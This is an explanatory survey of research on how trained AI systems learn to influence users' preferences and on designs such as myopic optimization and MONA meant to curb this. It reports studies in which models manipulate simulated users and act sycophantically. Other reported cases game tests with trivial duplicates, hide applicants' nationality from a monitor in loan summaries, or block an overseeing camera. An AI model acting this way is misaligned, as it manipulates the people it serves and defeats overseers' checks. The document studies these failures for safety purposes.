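# Training designs that limit an AI system's learned influence on people's preferences and beliefs

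## How ordinary training teaches a system to influence people

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions. A video platform trains its recommender on clicks and viewing time, and a chatbot's developer trains it on the ratings that users or paid annotators give its answers. These reactions depend both on what the system did and on the person's tastes, beliefs and mood. All of these change over time, partly because of the videos and answers themselves. So a system can earn better reactions either by serving people better or by changing them so that they react better to what it serves. AI safety researchers have proposed several training designs that would remove or weaken the reward for changing people. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from simulated users, game-like tasks and gridworlds (simple environments where a simulated agent moves between squares on a grid), and very little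 comes from people.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a news recommender, judged by how accurately it predicts clicks, to illustrate the problem. The system can change who its readers are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and drives away moderates, and if the remaining readers are easier to predict, accuracy rises even though nobody has changed their mind. The system can also change what a given reader wants, since exposure to a fake story tends to make it seem more accurate later (the illusory truth effect). Krueger and colleagues regard both as a form of cheating in a news service, because the designer specified the goal of accurate prediction but not how to achieve it. They add that a system's effect on its own data can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm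 makes its own prediction false by prompting the driver to brake.

### States, actions, rewards and hidden variables

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that led to high rewards. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the system takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) determines the reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

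Designers rarely count the far future in full. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives the common version of the return, with a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Only the next reward counts when the discount factor γ is 0, but rewards hundreds of steps away still matter when γ is close to 1. The other common method is to count rewards in full for a fixed number of steps H, called the optimization horizon, and ignore all later rewards.

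*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes a recommender in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the user and her history with the system, the action is the item offered, the reward is her feedback, and the transition function describes how the recommendation affects her. Changes in the user are therefore part of the environment, like anything else that responds to the system's actions.

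A platform can record a user's clicks, pauses and messages, but it cannot observe her thoughts directly. Theorists model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state changes as before but the system's observations give only incomplete information about it. The policy then has to choose each action based on the history of observations and actions. When the environment includes a person, much of the missing information is the hidden human state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that shape her reactions.

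### Controlling a variable that the system never represents

A system can learn to change its users to its advantage without any theory of them, because model-free reinforcement learning uses only observations and rewards, not a model of how the environment behaves. One simple method of this kind is the policy gradient. The system interacts with many users under its current policy, choosing actions partly at random. For each action, the training program adds up the rewards that followed within the horizon. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with above-average sums more probable and the others less probable, and repeats the process.

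A short piece of calculus explains why no model is necessary. The probability of a whole run is a product. Some of its factors are the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions, and the rest are the probabilities with which the environment, the user included, responded. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain the policy's parameters, so they vanish on differentiation. What remains is

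gradient of expected return = expected value of Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the history up to step t and Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards. The formula has no symbol for the user's preferences. They enter all the same, through Gₜ, because the rewards after step t came from a user whom the action at step t may have changed.

Suppose a recommender shows a furious political clip to a random tenth of its users, and some of them become absorbed in politics and click more for the rest of the week. Total clicks after the clip are higher on average, so training makes the system more likely to show it. This can happen even if no variable in the system represents "interest in politics" and nobody at the company wanted the result. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the same point with an online shop whose recommender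 learns to shift customers' tastes to maximize sales, at the customers' expense and without the shop intending it. The paper's claim that policies which exploit preference change are "bound to arise" once recommenders optimize long-term engagement is too strong, because it depends on how much the change increases the reward, how far ahead training counts rewards, and whether the system ever tries the actions that produce the change.

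Krueger and colleagues name these conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and experience, learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive to drive off unpredictable users can be present in a recommender for years and stay hidden, because the algorithm credits each recommendation only with its immediate result. A change to the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

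### Preferences that change, and the case of Bob

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, and it stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put a family of reward functions in its place. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- a set S of external states;
- a set Θ of possible human states θ;
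- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probabilities of the next external state and the next human state together;
- for every θ in Θ, a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ), which records how a person in state θ would evaluate that transition.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define it this broadly because current methods for learning a reward function from feedback cannot distinguish between these. They assume in their analysis that Θ and its dynamics are known, but the designer of a real system would have to estimate both.

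The hard part is choosing the objective, meaning a utility function over whole runs. Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the state and keeping a single reward function either leaves this choice open or makes it without argument, since such a function is naturally read as scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment. The DR-MDP allows other evaluations, such as how a person today rates something that would happen to her next year, when she will want different things. Once somebody has chosen an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (at worst with the entire history included in the state), and existing algorithms apply.

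Their smallest example has one external state and one person, Bob. At each step the system either does nothing or shows Bob conspiracy content. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, whatever he was before; doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He starts out natural. His evaluations are these:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
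|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Each row is a complete reward function, so natural Bob objects to the content even for times when he would have become a believer, and influenced Bob wants it even for times when he would have stopped believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

The paper gives these values for a parallel example, in which Diana lies tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want nudges when tired but does when energized. The states, transitions and numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people who would protect natural Bob would also let the trainer nudge Diana. If both judgments are right, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can produce both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws a similar lesson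 from the DR-MDP: alignment stays underdetermined until someone assumes which of a person's evolving preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers, and they offer their examples as proof that certain failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often real users end up like Bob.

### Influence and the incentive to influence

A claim that a system influenced Bob needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which always does nothing (a doubtful notion for a news feed, which has to show something). Let ξ be the sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, … that the person passes through during a run. Her natural evolution is the probability distribution of ξ under the inaction policy. A policy π influences her if

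P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | inaction).

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal for the objective.

Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad. A tutor who explains fractions influences the pupil. A system that keeps someone in a belief she would otherwise have outgrown also influences her, since preventing a change alters the distribution. The definition of an incentive is strict, because there is no incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the person alone. If natural Bob had rated the content at −170 instead of −100, always showing it would earn 30 over three steps (−170 + 100 + 100), the same as never acting (10 + 10 + 10). By the definition there would be no influence incentive, but a learner could still settle on either policy.

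Influence can also count as incentivized when it contributes nothing to the score. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. The best policy acts at random, and random actions may well push people off their natural course, so all optimal policies influence people. Tom Everitt and colleagues use a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which exists, roughly, when being able to set the person's state directly would change the utility the system could achieve. The random policy has no such incentive because it would gain nothing from that ability, whereas a system whose score depends on Bob's reactions would gain a great deal.

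The difference between influence as a side effect and influence that the objective rewards matters to designers because removing the reward leaves the side effects in place. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that removing an incentive to change people does not forbid changing them or create an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer this, since people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably milder than influence the objective rewards.

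A system's ability to influence people is separate from its incentive to do so. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents findings of the UK's AI Security Institute from nearly 100,000 participants, including gains of 12 to 16 percentage points in the persuasive ability of frontier models. These findings show that current models can influence real people, but not that any particular training objective rewards them for it. The incentive depends on the objective and the environment together, so the gridworld agents and simulated recommenders in this literature can have a strong incentive even though they couldn't persuade a real person of anything. However, no objective can give a system an incentive to influence a person if no policy available to it can affect that person, so each gain in ability expands the range of influence that training could reward.

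### When changing Bob pays

Recommenders that learn by reinforcement usually equate the reward at each step with the user's engagement at that step, and he supplies it in whatever state he is in by then. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective real-time reward:

maximize the expected value of Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), for t = 0, …, H − 1.

The system receives a reward of −100 the first time it shows Bob conspiracy content, because he has not yet been influenced. It receives 100 each time it shows him the content after that, because the first showing has influenced him. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step.

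| Optimization horizon H | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

In general inaction earns 10H and constant showing earns 100H − 200, so the lines cross between two steps and three. Mixed policies do no better. Delaying the conversion by a step gains 10 and forfeits 100, and stopping once Bob has become a believer costs 100 on the spot. From a horizon of three onwards, then, every optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the objective creates an influence incentive. With discounting over an endless run in place of a cut-off, the switch comes at γ = 0.55. The ability was there all along, since one showing is enough to convert him. (One table in the paper's appendix lists Bob among the cases where influence is optimal at every horizon. The values above contradict it, and so does the paper's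 main text.)

A learner may not find the optimal policy. Take one that begins by choosing at random, with equal odds, between showing the content and doing nothing at each of three steps. Its return averages −122.5 when it opens with the content and −57.5 when it opens by doing nothing, so early training discourages the first showing. But in the same runs Bob is sometimes already a believer, and then another showing brings 100 at once while stopping brings −100, so the learner soon learns to continue. (It does not observe Bob's state, but in this example its own last action reveals it.) Once it has learned to continue, opening with the content returns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for inaction, and training begins to favour the first showing. The learner thus learns the later showings before the first, and it learns the first only if it is still trying the content on natural Bob by then.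 A learner that stopped exploring early would not show him the content and, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, would fail to pursue an incentive that was present.

A defender of real-time reward may answer that converted Bob is better off, if the numbers are right, because he rates his life at 100 a step and natural Bob rated his at 10. Carroll and colleagues object that this assumes ratings by different selves share a scale and can be added up over time. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which also bears on both assumptions and seems to me more damaging to the defence, because the person prefers inaction in both of her states. In her initial state she rates inaction at 5 and the influencing action at 0; in her influenced state she rates them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, influencing her and then stopping earns 0 + 25, while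 leaving her alone earns 5 + 5. Real-time reward thus favours an action she wants in neither state, only because it leads her to give higher ratings. A defender can still argue that she ends up happier.

Chatbot training raises a related difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to tune a language model on human judgments, raters compare finished answers, so they have already read what the model wrote when they judge it. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues liken this to a final-reward objective, which scores the whole run by the person's last state. For Bob, that is worse than real-time reward. After one step of content, he is a believer and awards 100, whereas after one step of inaction he is still natural Bob and awards 10, so converting him earns more reward even at a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy in language models,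 the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, as a mild case of the same problem. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll 2024) reports that language models trained for users' thumbs-up learned to manipulate some simulated users.

### Where a designer can intervene

Under real-time reward, four features of the training together let the system earn more reward by converting Bob. The first showing gets credit for the later rewards. The feedback concerns the same action that changed him. Bob does the scoring after he has changed, and apart from his initial protest, the system loses no reward for changing him. Each of the designs below alters one or more of these features. In the table, the overseer is the person, group or model that supplies the training feedback, who may or may not be the user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes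 the penalty in the last row.

| Design | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Short optimization horizon | How far credit travels | Only the next few rewards count towards an action |
| Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) | How far credit travels, and what the reward contains | Only the immediate reward counts, and it includes the overseer's forecast of the action's later usefulness |
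| Decoupled approval | Which action the feedback concerns | The overseer judges a query action, which the training program samples independently of the action taken |
| Evaluation by initial preferences | Whose preferences score the outcome | Those the user held when training or interaction began |
| Natural-shift baseline | Whose preferences score the outcome | Those the user would have come to hold without the system |
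| Penalty on estimated preference shifts | What training subtracts from the reward | A charge that grows with the estimated shift in the user's preferences |

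## Shortening the optimization horizon

Under real-time reward, converting Bob raises the system's total reward only through the ratings he gives later, as a believer. The simplest remedy is myopic optimization, which ignores later ratings by training with a discount factor γ of 0, or an optimization horizon of one step. Only an action's immediate reward then reinforces it. In the policy gradient, the single reward for step t replaces the sum Gₜ.

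The argument for this design has two premises. The first is that influencing a person can raise only later rewards, because she has to change before she can react differently. The second is that a one-step learner gets no credit for later rewards. If both are true, training never favours an action because of its effect on the person. Bob's case fits the argument, since a one-step learner does not influence natural Bob.

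The system can still change Bob's beliefs as a side effect. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he prefers more of the content, so the best one-step policy keeps showing it to him, although he would return to his natural state if the system stopped. Suppose the learner explores by acting at random one step in ten, and half of those random actions show the content. Bob then has a 5% chance per step of becoming a believer when he is in his natural state, and a 5% chance per step of returning to that state once he believes. In the long run, he spends half his time as a conspiracy theorist, even though training never rewarded his conversion.

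### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by distinguishing three effects, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

A short horizon limits which influence training can discover. If forming a habit in a user takes at least twenty steps, a learner trained in ten-step runs never forms one and never receives the reward for it. This protection depends on the run ending. On a live platform, the horizon usually limits only how far back a reward is credited to earlier actions, and the same user comes back the next day. Influence can still build up over a long period if each step happens to be rewarded on its own.

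The horizon also decides whether influence repays its cost. Converting Bob is possible in one step but pays only from a horizon of three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call 2-reward DR-MDPs. These have finitely many states and no randomness, and the person has two possible states, an original one θₙ and an influenced one θᵢ. Only a particular action, taken in an external state that the system can reach, moves her from θₙ to θᵢ, and she can never go back. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, of following policy π from external state s and human state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state right after the influencing action. Theorem 1 then says that if some policy π satisfies

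r̄(π, s′, θᵢ) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θₙ) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence her, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a gain that grows over time. In a finite world without randomness, a fixed policy eventually repeats a loop, which alone determines its long-run average reward. Any reward the system gives up to influence the person is a one-time loss, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. After the change, the system averages more than ε per step above the best policy that leaves her alone. Its total advantage over h steps therefore exceeds εh once h is large enough, even after subtracting the initial loss.

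The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, since he recovers when the system does nothing, but his case involves the same tradeoff, with a gain of 90 per step against a fixed loss of 200. If the gain were 1 per step, the system would need a horizon of more than 200 steps for the total gain to exceed the loss. The theorem sets no minimum on the gain, so a permanent change that makes someone rate things very slightly higher is enough, whether or not she would have wanted it. It also does not give a horizon below which a designer is safe.

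Influence that is optimal at one horizon can stop being optimal at a longer one. In a case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible at a horizon of one, reduces reward at horizons of two to five, is optimal from six to fifteen, and reduces reward again from sixteen onwards, because the influenced person's ratings decline over time. In another of their examples, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they doubt that real settings alternate like this.

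The third effect is a drawback of short horizons. Some influence earns reward immediately but causes harm later, and a one-step learner gets no signal about that harm.

### Influence that pays within one step

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. A misleading headline earns more engagement than solid news, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the service. Suppose her reactions are worth the following:

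| Reader's state | Solid news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

Clickbait makes the reader disillusioned by the next step, and solid news restores her trust. When she is trusting, clickbait earns the system a reward of 8 and news earns 5. When she is disillusioned, clickbait earns 0 and news earns 1. A one-step system therefore alternates between clickbait and news, earning 9 every two steps, while a system that always served news would earn 10. With a horizon of two, the best plan for a trusting reader is news followed by clickbait, which earns 13, while clickbait followed by news earns 9. If the run ends after two steps, she gets clickbait at the second step. If the system replans at every step, it takes only the first action of each plan, so she gets news every time.

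A system can be rewarded immediately for an action that also changes the person, so the premise that influence is rewarded only later does not fully hold. Clickbait, for example, can get a click and leave the user disillusioned, a side effect that brings the system no reward. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender, say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they describe the test as successful. A longer horizon helps only with harm that eventually lowers the reward. A habit that a user regrets but keeps up may raise engagement for years, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to encourage addiction. They leave open whether current recommenders learn such strategies.

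The premise fails more seriously when the change itself increases the reward within the step, as can happen when users rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. The developer also chooses what counts as a step, which can be each word of a reply, the whole reply, or a whole conversation with one rating at the end. In the last case, "one-step" training rewards any persuasion during the conversation that improves the rating.

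Experiments show how much people can change within such a step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than lay people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers were 19 people from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a test with donations, the canvassers' effect was 6.6 points over the control condition, while the confidence interval for the AI's effect was 16.6 to 26.0. The people being persuaded also rated their conversation partners on seven mechanisms that might drive giving, such as emotional activation and information about what a donation achieves, and the AI scored higher on all seven.

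These effects come from whole dialogues, so their full size can't be attributed to a single reply. They measure what AI can do when persuasion is the task, not how often ordinary training produces the behaviour. But they suggest that a person can change considerably within one step, at least when the step is a conversation. A developer who relies on a short horizon therefore needs to consider when the feedback arrives as well as how many rewards count.

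### An outer loop can restore the incentive

The other premise, that a one-step learner gets no credit for later rewards, looks true by definition. Krueger and colleagues tested it with small environments that they call unit tests, each with an incentive that a myopic learner should miss. One is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

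| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next step by one point. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for steady defection. Cooperation counts as the failure here because it stands for changing the environment now to earn more later, as the recommender does with Bob. A myopic agent should defect. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by ordinary policy gradient with γ set to 0, and these agents almost always defected.

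Adding population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates and other settings, changed the result. This method trains many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and then randomly varies the learners' settings. The reward was the same as before, and each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. Yet large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that had cooperated earlier in the interval had better scores at the end of it and so were more likely to be copied. Selection therefore favored actions that increased later rewards, even though the learners' own updates did not account for those rewards.

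Cooperation also spread when the interval was a single step, even though that leaves no time for an investment to produce a return. Krueger and colleagues illustrate a possible mechanism with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, so the procedure replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2 for the same reason, while the original defector earns −1/2, the lowest of the five, because it has already defected once. The procedure then replaces the original defector with the copy, so the number of defectors stays at two and the other three agents keep cooperating.

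Two control experiments separate the explanations. When Krueger and colleagues used an outer policy-gradient loop to maximize the summed reward of the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than one, which fits the explanation based on a longer time scale. The other control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with γ at 0 and random exploration. If both previous actions were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2. But an agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly defects after defecting, for −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for 0, so its estimates make cooperation look better than it is. When the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in the state that follows cooperation, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without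 such a start, it always learned to defect. I therefore put more weight on the population results than on this one.

Krueger and colleagues' countermeasure, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a different learner gets the later benefit of its actions. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training, although populations of 10 with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

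Context swapping did not clearly help in the researchers' simulated news service, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic, and user types that like what they see return more often. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, even ordinary training produced some drift. With population-based training of 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the opportunity to influence their audience. Context swapping probably failed to reduce the shift clearly because the simulated audiences became so different that a recommender suited to one was no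 longer suited to the next.

All of these are toy environments, but selection over longer periods is common in practice. A company might train several recommenders on immediate clicks and keep whichever one retains the most users after a month. If one of them happens to make its users more dependent on the service, the company is more likely to keep it, even though every gradient update was based only on immediate clicks.

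### Retraining on long-term metrics

A system can also learn to optimize for the long term through its training labels. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the user's whole session. It chose one video at a time, but the watch time that followed each video depended on the system's later recommendations. They show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining its predictor on the results amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Retraining estimates how well each action turns out under the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate improves the policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the process converges on the best policy for the long-term metric.

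Bob shows how quickly this can happen. Let the metric be his total rating over the next three steps, and let each deployed policy include a few random trials, too rare to affect the totals much. The first policy does nothing. The table gives the totals that the predictor learns in each round:

| Policy that produced the data | Natural Bob, do nothing | Natural Bob, show content | Believer, do nothing | Believer, show content |
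|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −190 | −80 | 10 |
| Show content to believers only | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |

In the first round, showing natural Bob the content leads to a total of −190 (−100 − 100 + 10), because the system then stops and disappoints the new believer. The same data favour continuing with someone who already believes, so the second policy does that. Under this policy, a random showing to natural Bob leads to two more showings and a total of 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The third policy therefore converts him, although the system only picks the action with the highest predicted total.

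Retraining has this effect only if the label includes consequences that depend on the system's later actions and the data include some trials of the influencing action. If the label were only Bob's immediate rating, natural Bob's numbers would stay at 10 and −100 in every round, however often the company retrained. Carroll and colleagues say that poor estimates, changing conditions and the filters that platforms apply to recommendations may weaken the effect in practice, by an amount nobody has measured. Their rule of thumb is that such a recommender's effective horizon is the longest one in its metrics.

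A designer can avoid this by training and selecting only on immediate reactions, but the system then loses all information about delayed consequences, good or bad. Nothing in its training favors solid news over clickbait, or a dull first lesson over an entertaining distraction. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval is meant to restore that information.

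## Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, keeps one-step training but adds to the immediate reward an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) to counter reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. They target multi-step reward hacking, where the high return needs at least two steps working together. Converting Bob has this form under real-time reward, since the later showings earn reward only because of the first. None of their experiments involves a person whose preferences change, so the case for MONA as a protection against influence rests on its general argument and on analogy.

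### Immediate reward plus a forecast

At each state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of Σⱼ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ), for j = i + 1, …, T,

where T is the last step of the run. MONA looks for the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The immediate reward rᴵ is normally the reward the environment already supplied. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

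In the clickbait example, a one-step learner serves a trusting reader clickbait because it earns 8, while solid news earns 5. Suppose the second term is an editor's forecast of her next reaction, assuming the service will then offer solid news. The forecast is 5 if she still trusts the service and 1 if clickbait has disillusioned her. News then scores 5 + 5 = 10 and clickbait 8 + 1 = 9, so the learner serves news, even though training still doesn't reward it for anything that happens after the current step.

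In ordinary training, a learner develops foresight through trial and error, so it can pick up strategies that nobody understands. In MONA, the foresight comes from the overseer, so the learner has a reason to prepare for the future only in ways that look useful to the overseer. This works only if the overseer forecasts the consequences instead of waiting to observe them, because otherwise a strategy that nobody understood could earn approval by succeeding.

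The approval can come from a handwritten rule, people's scores, a model trained on those scores, or another AI system. It can be slow and expensive to produce, because training can take place long after the actions. For a policy-gradient learner, the programmer only has to split each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and perform the usual update.

Two results in the paper's appendix relate the quality of the forecast to the quality of the policy. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state. In the second case, MONA picks the action at each state that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard theorem, doing this at every state cannot lower the return.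 Both results concern the specified reward, so they guarantee nothing if that reward is wrong.

Paul Christiano proposed a precursor to this idea, approval-directed agents, in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly on reflection, rather than pursuing a goal in the world. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval term as a formal, testable version of a similar target. Introducing an interview with David Lindner, a core contributor to the method, Filan (2025) likewise describes it as optimizing actions against a person's sense of whether those actions are generally good.

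### Which incentives remain

The formal argument uses a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from a decision to the things it affects and from those things to the rewards that the decision-maker is trying to raise. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a simple test for the instrumental control incentive, the incentive to control something as a means to higher reward. A diagram allows such an incentive over a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to one of those rewards. For an ordinary learner choosing aᵢ, there is such a chain to every later reward:

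aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

For a MONA learner, only two short chains end in a reward that counts towards the decision:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ

In these diagrams, sᵢ is the state that the action directly affects. Theorem 3.1 follows from applying the test. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the run.

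The remaining incentive matters most when the overseer is a person the system can influence. If a rater has read a chatbot's answer before she scores it, her state of mind is part of sᵢ, and the chatbot can raise its approval by convincing her that the answer will turn out well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Under MONA, however, the chatbot gains nothing by making her more receptive today to get a higher score tomorrow.

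The theorem depends on which arrows the designer leaves out of the diagram. If the overseer sees later outcomes before giving approval, an arrow runs from later states into rᴬᵢ and the incentive to control those states returns. Selecting among trained systems by their long-run results, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training, adds a similar path outside the diagram. The theorem also doesn't rule out accidents, because an action that sets up a later hack may happen to earn a good immediate reward, and a MONA agent will then take it. Farquhar and colleagues regard such accidents as much less dangerous than a search for hacks, since long strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

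### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial environments. Two of them use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps. In these, ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback on each step, and the feedback on the first step served as the approval. Ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward for the second, while MONA credited each step only with its own reward.

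In the coding environment, the model reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program that should pass them. A frozen copy of Gemini judges whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for the program is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with separate tests that the model never saw. Because Gemini already solved such problems well, they prompted it to behave like a bad programmer. This left room for improvement but, they admit, probably changed how it explored.

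Across ten random seeds per method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward but worse programs than MONA. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The judge accepted the tests because each copy was correct. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function and scored better on the hidden tests. Some of the same tricks appeared during its training, but the training did not reward the first step for making the second easier.

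The second environment uses made-up loan applications. The model summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The model receives +1 if its decision matches a label and −1 otherwise. The researchers generated the labels so that the applicant's cash flow predicts them 70% of the time and nationality always does. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

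Ordinary training exceeded that ceiling in this environment, while MONA roughly reached it (five seeds each). Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to word its summaries so that they conveyed the applicant's nationality without the monitor detecting it.

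Two further results complicate the interpretation. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still concealed it. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, in which case the concealment did not arise from pressure to evade the monitor. The researchers also had an untrained copy of Gemini make decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, this copy received nearly as much reward as the trained model, so the hack needed little coordination between the steps. The trained model did much better with its own summaries only later in training. The experiment therefore demonstrates a multi-step hack that grew out of something close to a single-step hack.

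The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the expected future reward of a well-behaved policy from each state and added random noise with standard deviation ε to represent poor foresight.

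The researchers then varied the optimization horizon from 1 to 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform the task reliably, but even at high noise some horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers could set whether the hack required one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When it required more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

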